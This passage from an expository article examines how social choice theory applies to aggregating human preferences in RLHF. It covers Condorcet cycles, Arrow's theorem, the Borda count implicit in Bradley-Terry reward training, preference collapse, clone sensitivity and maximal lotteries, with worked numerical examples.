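If A beats B and B beats C, the left side is positive, so more people must rank the responses A, B, C than C, B, A. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A contains three such pairs of majorities, so some people must rank the responses A, B, C, some B, C, A, and some C, A, B. Value restriction excludes at least one of these three rankings, and at least one of the three needed for a cycle in the opposite direction.

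A population with only two rankings can't have a cycle, even if the rankings are exact opposites. The split is bad for whichever camp loses, but the majority's order stays consistent. A cycle needs at least three groups that disagree in a particular way.

In a large population, each possible ranking of three responses will probably have at least one supporter, so value restriction will fail. But a few people with unusual rankings do not by themselves create a cycle. Elsholtz and List also give an exact test, a version of an earlier result by Miller, that counts how many people hold each ranking. The test first removes pairs of people with opposite rankings. There is a cycle exactly when the people left over hold three rankings that are rotations of one another, such as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and fewer than half of them hold any one ranking. Among the hundred annotators, the five who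 rank the responses A, C, B cancel five of those who rank them B, C, A. That leaves groups of 35, 15 and 40. Each has fewer than 45 of the remaining 90 people, so there is a cycle. If ten of the 35 moved to the group of 40, that group would have 50 of the 90 and the cycle would disappear.

### Judging on several dimensions

Responses rarely differ only in length. Annotators may also care about firmness, tact and accuracy, and with two or more dimensions there is usually no median voter of the kind Black's argument requires.

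Suppose that responses vary in length and firmness, so that each is a point on a plane, and that three annotators each prefer responses closer to their own ideal point. If the three ideals form a triangle, every response loses to some other in a majority vote. No response can be on all three sides of the triangle, so there is always a side it isn't on. Moving the response to the nearest point on that side brings it closer to the ideals at both ends, so those two annotators prefer the new response and outvote the third.

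Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a population avoids this only in special cases. In general, a response is unbeaten only if each annotator who wants to move away from it in one direction is matched by another who wants to move in exactly the opposite direction. Suppose one of five annotators has an ideal point at the centre of a plane, and the other four have theirs at equal distances to the north, south, east and west. The central response is then a Condorcet winner. But if the eastern annotator's ideal point shifts slightly north, the northern, eastern and western annotators, who form a majority, would all prefer a response slightly to the north and very slightly to the west of the centre. The central response is then no longer a Condorcet winner, and neither is any other response.

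McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that when voters prefer options closer to their ideals and there is no majority winner, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. With three annotators, three votes are enough to reach a response that all three like less than the original. Suppose their ideal responses form a triangle with sides 6 units long, and the response starts at its centre. In each vote, two annotators move the response to just short of its mirror image across the line through their ideals. This brings it slightly closer to both of them, however far it moves from the third.

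| Response | Annotators who voted for the move | Distance from annotator 1's ideal | Distance from annotator 2's ideal | Distance from annotator 3's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the triangle | None | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| After the first vote | 1 and 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| After the second vote | 1 and 3 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| After the third vote | 2 and 3 | 12.5 | 9.2 | 6.9 |

A majority supported each step, but the last response is at least about twice as far from each annotator's ideal as the first response is. All three annotators would vote to return to the first response, which completes a cycle.

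*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result well beyond preferences based on distance. If everyone's preferences are continuous and no two people's preferences coincide locally, virtually every point belongs to a single cycle. A developer who kept replacing the model's response with one that a majority preferred could therefore end up with almost any response.

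These results show that such paths exist, but not that anyone would follow them. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, finds that majority voting pulls strongly towards the centre of the space, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end there. In the example, someone had to choose the three proposals carefully. At the second vote, for instance, all three annotators would have preferred many points inside the triangle to the one proposed.

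Central responses can also come close to being winners. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which no alternative can get a majority of more than 64% against the favourite of the mean voter, whose ideal is the average of everyone's. This holds for any number of dimensions, but the conditions exclude populations that split into separate clusters. Groups with systematically different priorities form such clusters, and they are also the most likely source of a lasting cycle. In the triangle, two of the three annotators (67%) can agree to move away from the centre.

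A rule that replaced a response only if at least 64% of people preferred another would keep A or C in the running example, since the largest majorities against them are 60% and 55%, respectively. It would reject B because 80% prefer A. This weaker standard doesn't satisfy every majority, but it does separate B from A and C by the size of the majority against each.

### Arrow's theorem

So far, a single order has had to agree with majority voting. Since majorities can contradict one another, we might look for another rule that turns everyone's rankings into a common order, perhaps one that uses majority preferences when they are consistent and something else when they form a cycle. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every such rule has a flaw. If there are at least three responses, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

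- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible preference profile.
- Transitivity: the rule produces a consistent order, so if it places A above B and B above C, it places A above C.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the rule places A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule orders A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where they put C.
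- Non-dictatorship: no one person's preferences always prevail.

The theorem applies to reward models, because scores put the responses in a consistent order. If developers had everyone's rankings, any method of turning them into scores would violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

If people divide equally between the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A rule that compares each pair separately and treats all people and all responses alike must treat these three results alike, so it either produces a cycle or declares all three responses equal. Arrow's theorem is much more general than this argument, because it replaces equal treatment with the far weaker condition that there is no dictator.

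*Salvaging Majority Rule* (Starr and Kravitz, 2009) points out that Arrow's theorem no longer holds if any one of its conditions is dropped. If we allow a dictator, society can adopt one person's transitive preferences. If we give up the Pareto condition, we can use a fixed ranking that ignores everyone's preferences. If we give up unrestricted domain and allow only single-peaked preferences, majority voting works.

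Giving up independence allows rules such as the Borda count, which orders responses by the share of people who prefer them to a rival, averaged over all rivals. For the hundred annotators, A's average is 60%, C's is 52.5% and B's is 37.5%, so the order is A, C, B. But suppose the 35 people who rank the responses A, B, C switch to A, C, B. C's average rises to 70% and A's stays at 60%, so C moves ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

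Under the Borda count, the outcome can depend on which other responses the developer happens to include, which is a real drawback. But this isn't obviously undemocratic. The Borda count gives everyone's ranking the same weight, and it is reasonable to think that whether people rank another response between A and C is relevant to how strongly they prefer one to the other.

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule sees only rankings. If we could measure people's utilities, we could add them up and satisfy the other conditions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses additional structure of this kind. It shows that maximising total welfare becomes a linear optimisation problem in linear social choice, where each person's preferences come from weights on a response's features.

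### Does this make alignment impossible?

Mishra (2023) draws much stronger conclusions in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can align a model through RLHF while respecting democratic norms, and from a theorem by Sen that aligning a model with everyone through RLHF is impossible.

The first argument is weak because it assumes an unrestricted domain. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule satisfies the other conditions for every profile, but a developer training a model has one particular population, and the theorem doesn't show that this population is impossible to satisfy. If its majorities don't form a cycle, majority voting gives a consistent order that meets the Pareto condition, depends only on pairwise preferences and gives everybody an equal vote. Liu and colleagues' theorem is more useful here because it identifies which populations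 cause the problem for scores that follow majorities. Even those populations may have a Condorcet winner, which is all a developer needs if the model is to give one answer.

Mishra's example has a cycle: 30% of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins if we count only first choices. If we instead eliminate output 3, which has the fewest first choices, and transfer its votes, output 1 wins by 55 to 45. (Mishra swaps the winners of these two rules.) The example shows that reasonable rules can give different answers, which is a weaker conclusion than that no acceptable rule exists.

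The second argument relies on Sen's 1970 theorem about individual rights. Suppose at least two people each have a private matter, meaning a pair of outcomes that their own preference should decide between. Sen showed that no rule can respect these rights and the Pareto condition for every profile. In his example, a prude and a lewd person differ over who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

Mishra adapts this to two people who judge three statements about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it isn't, and (3) its agenda is too complicated for either label. The first person ranks them 3, 1, 2, and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. The first person's right puts 3 above 1, and the second's puts 2 above 3. But these rankings produce no contradiction, because the two people agree only that 3 is better than 1. A model that answered with statement 2 would respect both rights and the Pareto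 condition. There would be a contradiction if the second person ranked the statements 1, 2, 3. Both people would then prefer 1 to 2, while their rights would put 2 above 3 and 3 above 1, which is a cycle.

Sen's theorem is correct despite the faulty example, but it probably doesn't apply to a model that gives everyone the same response. A choice between two shared responses affects all users, so it doesn't seem to be any one person's private matter. Such rights make more sense when users can receive different responses and each has a say over their own. In that case, the conflict arises only if people also care about what others receive, as the prude and the lewd person do.

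Mishra also claims that any model trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Neither theorem supports this. In the population where 60 people rank the responses A, B, C and 40 rank them C, B, A, a model that answers with A gives the 60 their first choice. The other 40 get their last choice because the two groups disagree, as they would under any voting rule.

His practical recommendation, that developers disclose the voting rule they use to combine people's judgements, is sounder. This would matter to users when a population's preferences form a cycle, because the choice of rule can change the winner. With the hundred annotators, the Borda count chooses A, but if we eliminate B and transfer its 20 votes, C beats A by 60 to 40.

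## What does reward-based training do with conflicting preferences?

If a reward model can give each response any score, Bradley–Terry training implicitly ranks responses by Borda count, which is their average vote share against their rivals. For the hundred annotators, training therefore puts A first, although 60 of them prefer C to A.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose we know what share of the population prefers each response to each other one. Fitting the scores then means minimising the loss

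L(r) = − Σ P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of responses contributes one term for the people who prefer y and another for the people who prefer z.

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z)

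where both sums run over y's rivals z. The right side is y's Borda score multiplied by the number of rivals, and the left side is the reward model's prediction of the same quantity. The fitted scores must therefore get each response's average result right, but they can get the individual results wrong.

If r(y) is higher than r(z), the reward model predicts that y will beat z and will do better than z against every other rival. So y has the higher predicted average and therefore the higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the theorem about RLHF.

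For the hundred annotators, the Borda scores are 60% for A, 52.5% for C and 37.5% for B, and the best-fitting rewards are about 0.27, 0.07 and −0.34 respectively.

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first response | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 65% |
| B over C | 55% | 40% |
| C over A | 60% | 45% |

Every prediction in the table is 15 points too low. That shortfall is the cyclic part of the annotators' preferences, which no set of scores can represent. The order A, C, B contradicts two of the three majorities, while C, A, B would have contradicted only one, the 55 people who prefer B to C.

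The derivation assumes that each response is compared with every rival equally often. Developers usually sample the responses from a model, so common responses appear as rivals more often than rare ones. Halpern and colleagues therefore define the Borda score as the chance that people prefer a response to a rival drawn from whatever distribution supplied the comparisons. In the example, A leads because of its large win over B. If B made up less than two ninths of the rivals (about 22%), C would score higher than A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats Dai and Fleisig's point that the model changes while developers collect data. If one round of training makes B rare, the next round may favour a different response even though nobody's preferences have changed.

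### When the Borda count passes over a majority's favourite

A response that beats each of the others head-to-head can still lose under the Borda count, even when there is no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five annotators rank three responses y₁, y₂, y₃ from best to worst, and the other three rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. Response y₃ beats each of the others by 3 to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But y₁ has the highest Borda score, 70% compared with 60% for y₃, because all five annotators prefer it to y₂ and two prefer it to y₃.

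These preferences contain no cycle, so some set of scores agrees with every majority. Standard training produces a different set because it fits averages rather than majorities. A policy fully optimised against those scores would always answer with y₁, although three of the five annotators like y₃ best.

This is not obviously a mistake. Everyone ranks y₁ first or second, while two annotators rank y₃ last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower but stronger support. If every step down a ranking reduced each person's utility by the same amount, the Borda winner would also have the highest average utility.

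The Borda count also never ranks a response first if it loses the majority vote against every rival. The responses' Borda scores average 50%, because a vote for one response in a comparison is a vote against the other. Such a response scores below 50%, so some other response scores higher. By the same argument, a Condorcet winner scores above 50% and never comes last.

The Borda count works well when we add response D, the survey of reasonable answers that everyone ranks second. D's Borda score is 67%, compared with 53% for A, 48% for C and 32% for B, so the Borda count chooses D, which is also the Condorcet winner.

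The usual objection is that this rewards blandness. A cautious reply that nobody minds can outscore a direct one that many people love and others hate. The cautious reply may well be the better default for a question about a quarrel with a neighbour, but someone who asks for a funny poem is less likely to want one.

### From scores to a single answer

Once the reward model is fixed, the KL penalty determines how far the policy moves towards the top-scoring response. For a given prompt, the best policy has an exact formula, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives as

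π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

Training multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the response's score. The symbol ∝ means that we then rescale the results to add up to 1. As the penalty weight τ shrinks, the factors for different scores differ more.

If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, the hundred annotators produce the following policies.

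| Penalty weight τ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 88% | Less than 1% | 11% |
| 0.01 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The reference model can delay this concentration on A as τ decreases, but not prevent it. Suppose the reference model gives C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. With τ = 0.1, the trained policy still gives C about 93% of the time, but with τ = 0.01 it almost always gives A.

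Reward-based training can narrow a model's outputs toward the majority's preference, which is known as preference collapse. This can happen even when the preferences contain no cycle and the reward model has no error. When 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, a Bradley–Terry reward can fit the split exactly by scoring A 0.04 above B. If the reference model gives both equally often, a policy trained with a KL penalty weight of τ = 1 reproduces the 51 to 49 split. With τ = 0.01, it gives A 98% of the time.

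Collapse to a single answer is desirable when a question has one correct answer. Liu and colleagues worry mainly about prompts that ask for opinions, where always giving the majority's answer suppresses the minority's.

In a population with a cycle, very small differences can determine which answer the policy collapses to. When the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B are each held by a third of the population, every response has a Borda score of 50%. All the rewards are then equal, so the policy stays identical to the reference model whatever the value of τ, just as it would if nobody had any preferences.

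Now suppose the groups have 34, 33 and 33 members. A's Borda score rises to 50.5%, B's stays at 50% and C's falls to 49.5%. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy outputs A 38% of the time with τ = 0.1, 75% with τ = 0.01, and over 99.99% with τ = 0.001. Yet 66 of the 100 people prefer C to A. If the extra person had joined the second group instead, the policy would have collapsed to B.

These figures describe the exact optimum. Real training stops short of it, and sampling error in the comparisons would be much larger than a gap of half a percentage point. Which response wins in a nearly symmetric cycle is therefore nearly random.

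Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, but it inherits the same aggregation problem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes. Developers rearrange the formula above so that τ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) serves as the score of y, then minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss. With complete data and a policy free to take any form, DPO would reach the same optimum as training with a reward model.

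### Taking a majority vote before training

Many developers collect several verdicts on a pair of responses and keep only the majority verdict, so an 80 to 20 result and a 55 to 45 result look the same in the training data. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the implicit voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many other responses they beat.

The reason lies in the equation for the Borda count. A majority label replaces each P(y ≻ z) with 1 or 0, so the right side becomes the number of rivals that y beats. (When the majorities don't form a cycle, larger gaps between the scores always fit such labels better, so the best scores are infinite. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite without changing the order.)

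A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so it always comes first under Copeland's rule. With the five annotators, y₃ has two wins, y₁ has one and y₂ has none. A reward model trained on majority labels would therefore score y₃ highest.

Rewards based on Copeland's rule do not resolve the cycle in the hundred annotators' preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rule counts how many rivals each option beats and ignores the margins, so A's large win over B counts for no more than B's narrow win over C. Each option beats one rival, so all three get the same score and training leaves the policy the same as the reference model.

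Small panels only partly change the rule. Suppose a large population splits in the same proportions as the five annotators, so 60% prefer y₃ to y₁. Panels of three get this preference wrong often enough that y₁ still ranks first when their labels are averaged. With panels of five, y₃ ranks first. If only one person judges each pair, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons, the rule remains the Borda count, because averaging many individual judgments gives the share of the population that prefers each response.

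### Many versions of the same answer

Language models often phrase the same answer in many ways. If the comparisons include several versions, each counts as a separate alternative, which can change the Borda winner.

Suppose the data contain several copies of C, and people are indifferent between them. With one or two copies in total, A has the highest Borda score. With three to six, C does. With seven, B and C tie, and with eight or more, B has the highest score because it beats every copy by 55 to 45. The annotators have the same opinions in every case. Copeland's rule is even more sensitive to copies, since a second copy of C is enough to give B the most wins.

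Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward training can reverse its ranking of two responses when a copy of a third is added. In their example, response a has an average win rate of 53% and b has 50%, counting each response as winning half its comparisons with itself. Adding an exact copy of a third response, c, lowers a to 51% and raises b to 53.5%, and the reward model then scores b above a.

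Developers can merge exact copies before training, but two replies that differ by a synonym are harder to detect. Procaccia and colleagues therefore want a training method in which adding a near-copy of an existing response barely changes any score. They weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. The loss multiplies each comparison's term by the weights of both responses.

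Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, with responses at three of its corners. The bottom right response, which is between the other two, has a weight of 0.25, and the top right and bottom left responses have 0.375 each. If we add a near-duplicate a short distance from the top right response, those two have a combined weight of 0.42, split very unequally. The bottom left response's weight only falls to 0.34, and the bottom right response's to 0.24.

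Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator with different tastes for food, art and romance. Under the standard reward model, romantic descriptions had the highest average score, but descriptions of art scored highest when the data included extra near-duplicates. The weighted version's scores changed little. Procaccia and colleagues present this as one example of the problem and make no claim about how often it occurs. Ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct groups.

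The weighted method also needs a measure of distance between responses, and the choice of measure can decide which response wins. In the running example, the copies of C would together get the same weight as a single C. A would then come first only if B had more than two ninths of the total weight, which depends on how much of the response space lies closest to B. Two developers could therefore train different models from the same comparisons if one thinks of B as a single narrow answer and the other thinks of it as a family of answers.

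### Reversing a unanimous preference

A reward model that can score each response independently always satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, anyone who prefers z to some other response also prefers y to that response, so y has the higher Borda score. But a real reward model is a single function that must score responses to every prompt, including prompts no annotator has seen. Changing the score of one response changes the scores of others.

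*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) studies rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. It proves that such a reward, trained on annotators' preferences, can rank response z above response y even though every annotator prefers y. This holds for the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of other convex losses, even if the developer has every annotator's complete ranking.

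The construction uses three responses and a near-duplicate of each. The features could be, for example, detail and warmth, measured from an arbitrary zero point. In this example, 60 people give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, while the other 40 give detail a weight of −1 and don't care about warmth.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
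| U′ | 1.9 | 1 | 0.51 |
| V | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| V′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.29 |
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

Everybody prefers W′ to W. The 40 like it because it is less detailed, and for the 60 the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward assigns a weight of about 0.22 to detail and only 0.09 to warmth, so W′ scores below W.

This happens because most comparisons are between responses that differ much more than W and W′ do. U beats V by 60 to 40, and they differ only in detail, so the weight on detail must be positive. V also beats W by 60 to 40, with the same difference in detail, so detail accounts for most of that result and warmth for little. The unanimous preference for W′ affects the fit only slightly because its features are so close to W's.

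Averaging the annotators' own weights would have avoided the reversal. The average weights are 0.2 for detail and 1.8 for warmth, so W′ scores above W. In general, if every annotator's weights give one response a higher score than another, the average weights do too. But comparisons don't reveal those weights directly, and minimising the loss doesn't recover their average.

The gap in this example is tiny. Large reward models also learn their features instead of keeping them fixed, so a flexible enough model could score W′ correctly. But according to Halpern and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to richer families of reward models. Annotators rarely agree completely, but a method that can override a unanimous preference gives even less assurance that it will respect one shared by 95% of people.

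Training on majority labels doesn't solve this problem either. Ge and colleagues show that it makes a linear reward agree with every majority whenever some choice of weights can do so. But any linear method that uses only the winner of each majority vote can still reverse a unanimous preference, because it treats a vote of 100 to 0 like one of 51 to 49.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. It first excludes every ranking that reverses a unanimous preference or that no choice of weights could produce. Among the responses that some remaining ranking puts first, it chooses the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place in the same way. At least one ranking always remains, because each annotator's own ranking passes both tests. In the example, the rule would adopt the ranking of the 60, which puts W′ above W. A developer would need to know only the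 winner of each majority vote and which preferences are unanimous, but the rule applies only to rewards that are linear in fixed features.

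## If no single answer is stable, is some random mixture of answers?

Some random mixture of answers is always stable if we compare mixtures by their average margins. For the hundred annotators, the stable mixture gives A with probability 1/9, B with probability 2/9 and C with probability 2/3. Social choice theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984.

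### A game between two lotteries

Suppose that one model draws its response from lottery p and a rival draws from lottery q. An annotator picked at random then chooses the better response. The expected margin of p over q is

M(p, q) = Σ p(y) q(z) M(y, z)

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses, and a response has a margin of zero against itself. The annotator prefers p's response with probability 1/2 + M(p, q)/2, if we count two identical responses as half a win each. A lottery p is maximal if M(p, q) is at least zero for every q, so that no rival wins more than half of the comparisons.

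We can treat this as a game in which one player chooses p and the other chooses q. The first player scores M(p, q) and the second scores −M(p, q), so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because M(q, p) = −M(p, q).

If the players could choose only fixed responses, choosing second would be better, because every response loses to another. The first player's best choice is C, which loses by 0.10 to the best reply.

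The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, implies that this disadvantage disappears when the players can choose lotteries:

max_p min_q M(p, q) = min_q max_p M(p, q)

The left side, v, is the best margin the first player can guarantee when the second sees p before choosing q. The right side is the first player's margin when the second must choose q before seeing p. Because the game is symmetric, the second player can then guarantee v, which leaves the first with −v. The two sides are equal, so v = −v and v must be zero. Some lottery therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against every other.

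The argument assumes nothing about the margins, so a maximal lottery exists for every population and any finite set of responses. It is also easy to compute. The margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against its responses, so we only need to check p against each fixed response. With n responses, this gives n linear inequalities, which standard linear programming software can solve. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) add in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that the maximal lottery is unique for almost every population, and always unique when the number of annotators is odd.

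### Solving a cycle of three

Suppose A beats B by a margin of a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c. A maximal lottery must then give all three responses some probability. If it left out C, for example, it would lose to A unless it always gave A, in which case it would lose to C.

Any lottery has an expected margin of zero against itself, and this is the average of its margins against the responses it contains. For a maximal lottery none of those margins is negative, so each must be exactly zero:

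- Against A: c · p(C) − a · p(B) = 0
- Against B: a · p(A) − b · p(C) = 0
- Against C: b · p(B) − c · p(A) = 0

The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio b : c : a. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

For the hundred annotators, a is 0.60, b is 0.10 and c is 0.20, so the lottery draws A with probability 1/9, B with 2/9 and C with 2/3. Against a rival that always answers with A, the lottery loses by 0.60 when it draws B and wins by 0.20 when it draws C. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and the gain are both 0.133, so they cancel out. The same happens against a rival that always answers with B or always answers with C.

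Reward-based training would choose A, which has the highest Borda score, but the maximal lottery gives A less often than B or C. A's large win over B raises A's Borda score. In the lottery, the same win makes B risky to include and makes C more useful, because C beats A. The table compares these two policies with one that always answers with C and one that gives each answer in proportion to how many people rank it first.

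| Policy | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Always C | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% | 48% | 60% | 47% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the maximal lottery has a win rate that never falls below 50% against any rival, though it doesn't beat any of them either. Always answering A ties with the lottery but loses to a rival that answers C.

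### Where convexity does the work

The existence of a stable lottery is a case of a more general result about choice without transitive preferences. As Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, recount, Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that a set of options contains one to which no other is preferred if three conditions hold:

- The set is non-empty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members.
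- Preferences are continuous, so a tiny change in two options doesn't reverse a strict preference between them.
- Preferences are convex, so if someone prefers y to x and z to x, they also prefer any mixture of y and z to x.

The theorem doesn't assume transitivity. One proof starts by supposing that every option x has something preferred to it. Continuity and compactness then let us construct a continuous rule that moves each x to a mixture of options preferred to x. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous rule from a compact convex set to itself must leave at least one option where it was. That option would be a mixture of options preferred to it, so by convexity it would be preferred to itself, which is impossible.

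The proof requires the set of options to be convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, because otherwise the rule could lead outside the set. It also requires any mixture of improvements to be an improvement. Three fixed responses fail the first requirement, but lotteries over them meet both. A mixture of lotteries is itself a lottery, and a lottery q beats p when M(q, p) > 0. This inequality is linear in q, so any mixture of two lotteries that beat p also beats p.

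A convex set of options doesn't guarantee a stable answer. The three annotators whose ideal responses form a triangle have a convex set to choose from and continuous preferences, yet a majority can improve on every response. The missing condition is convexity of the majority's preferences. From the centre of the triangle, each pair of annotators would accept a move to just short of the centre's mirror image across the side that joins their ideals. The average of these three improvements is the centre again, so it is not an improvement.

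Sonnenschein's theorem concerns a single preference relation. *Equilibrium in abstract economies without ordered preferences* (Shafer and Sonnenschein, 1975) extends the approach to several players, each of whose preferences and available options can depend on what the others choose. The economist Donald Campbell restates the four conditions that guarantee an equilibrium, in which no player has an available alternative that they prefer. Each player's set of possible choices is non-empty, compact and convex. The options available to a player vary continuously with the others' choices. Preferences have an open graph, a form of continuity. No player's choice is ever a mixture of choices that the player likes better. Under these conditions, an equilibrium exists even if the players' preferences are cyclic or they cannot compare some options.

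These theorems show that a stable choice exists but give no formula for it. Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility has enough structure for us to calculate one. *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) applies it to cyclic preferences and to social choice. Expected utility gives each lottery p a number u(p), so preferences are always transitive. SSB utility instead gives each pair of lotteries a number φ(p, q), which is positive when the person prefers p. Skew-symmetry means φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q). Bilinearity means the number for a mixture is the weighted average of the numbers for its parts. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

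A person's preferences have an SSB representation if they are continuous and convex and satisfy a symmetry condition, which makes the strength of a preference for p over q the negative of the strength for q over p. They need not be transitive or satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires anyone who prefers p to q to prefer a coin toss between p and r to a coin toss between q and r.

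The expected margin M is an SSB function. Each annotator's preferences can be written as a function φ that equals 1 when they prefer the first response and −1 when they prefer the second. Averaging these functions over the population gives M. The hundred annotators as a group therefore have the kind of preferences that Fishburn described in individuals.

Fishburn and Rosenthal, in *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences* (1986), consider games with finitely many players and strategies where each player has SSB preferences. A proof exactly analogous to John Nash's shows that such games have a Nash equilibrium, meaning a choice for each player that is a best reply to the others'. Players in these games can randomise to hide what they are about to do, as in rock-paper-scissors, or to settle a cycle in their own preferences. Nobody is trying to outguess a language model that gives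 advice about a neighbour, so only the cycle gives the model a reason to randomise.

### Which responses receive probability

A maximal lottery puts all its probability on one response exactly when that response loses to no other. If there are no ties, that response is the Condorcet winner. If the model can also give D, the survey of views that all hundred annotators rank second, the maximal lottery always gives D, despite the cycle among A, B and C. Any lottery that sometimes gave another response would lose to D on average.

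Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a stable fixed response exists only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that the stable lottery is then unique. If there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery contains at least three responses. It can't contain just two, because a majority would prefer one of them to the other, and always giving the preferred one would beat the lottery.

A maximal lottery also never leaves the Smith set, whose members each beat everything outside it. Suppose a lottery sometimes gave a response from outside the Smith set. Remove the outside responses and scale up the probabilities of the rest. When the old lottery draws a response from inside the set, the two lotteries tie on average. When it draws one from outside, the new lottery wins. The new lottery therefore beats the old one, which can't have been maximal. (If the old lottery contained only outside responses,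 any member of the Smith set would beat it.)

The mixture may leave out part of the Smith set. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates choosing between four budgets: 25 delegates rank them A, B, C, D; 20 rank them B, A, C, D; 45 rank them C, A, D, B; and 10 rank them D, B, C, A. A beats D, D beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so all four are in the Smith set. A beats B by 0.40, while B beats C and C beats A by only 0.10 each. The formula for three options gives probabilities of 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C, which leaves D with zero.

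This lottery remains maximal when D is available. D beats B by 55 to 45 but loses to both A and C by 90 to 10, so on average the lottery beats D by a margin of 0.65. D is in the Smith set because it beats B, but the lottery gives it zero probability.

Fishburn observed that responses everyone considers worse than some other response also get zero probability. If everyone prefers y to z, moving z's probability to y never makes a lottery worse and sometimes makes it better. A reward model with limited features can rank z above y, so excluding z is an advantage, at least for a method that has all the margins.

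Maximal lotteries tend to include few responses. Brandl and colleagues report simulations by Brandt and Seedig with up to 30 alternatives, in which maximal lotteries contained fewer than four on average. A maximal lottery is therefore unlikely to preserve the whole range of a population's views. For example, when 51 people prefer A and 49 prefer B, it always gives A.

### The case from axioms

One reason to use a maximal lottery is that it does not lose on average. Another is that every other rule fails at least one of two consistency requirements from voting theory.

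The first requirement, population-consistency, is that if two separate groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined population should be able to choose it too. Maximal lotteries meet this requirement because the margins in the combined population are weighted averages of the margins in the two groups, so a lottery that doesn't lose in either group doesn't lose when they are combined.

Composition-consistency concerns versions of the same answer, meaning a group of responses that every annotator ranks next to each other, in any order. Adding another version must not change the probability of any response outside the group. The versions must also split their total probability in the same proportions as if they were the only responses available.

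Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both requirements. Their theorem also assumes, among other basic properties, that a lone annotator choosing between two responses gets the one they prefer, that the lotteries change continuously with the population (in a technical sense that still permits jumps at a tie), and that the rule rarely selects more than one lottery. No rule that picks responses without assigning probabilities can satisfy both requirements. The original proof describes a population by the share of people who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result to the usual setting, with a finite number of individual voters.

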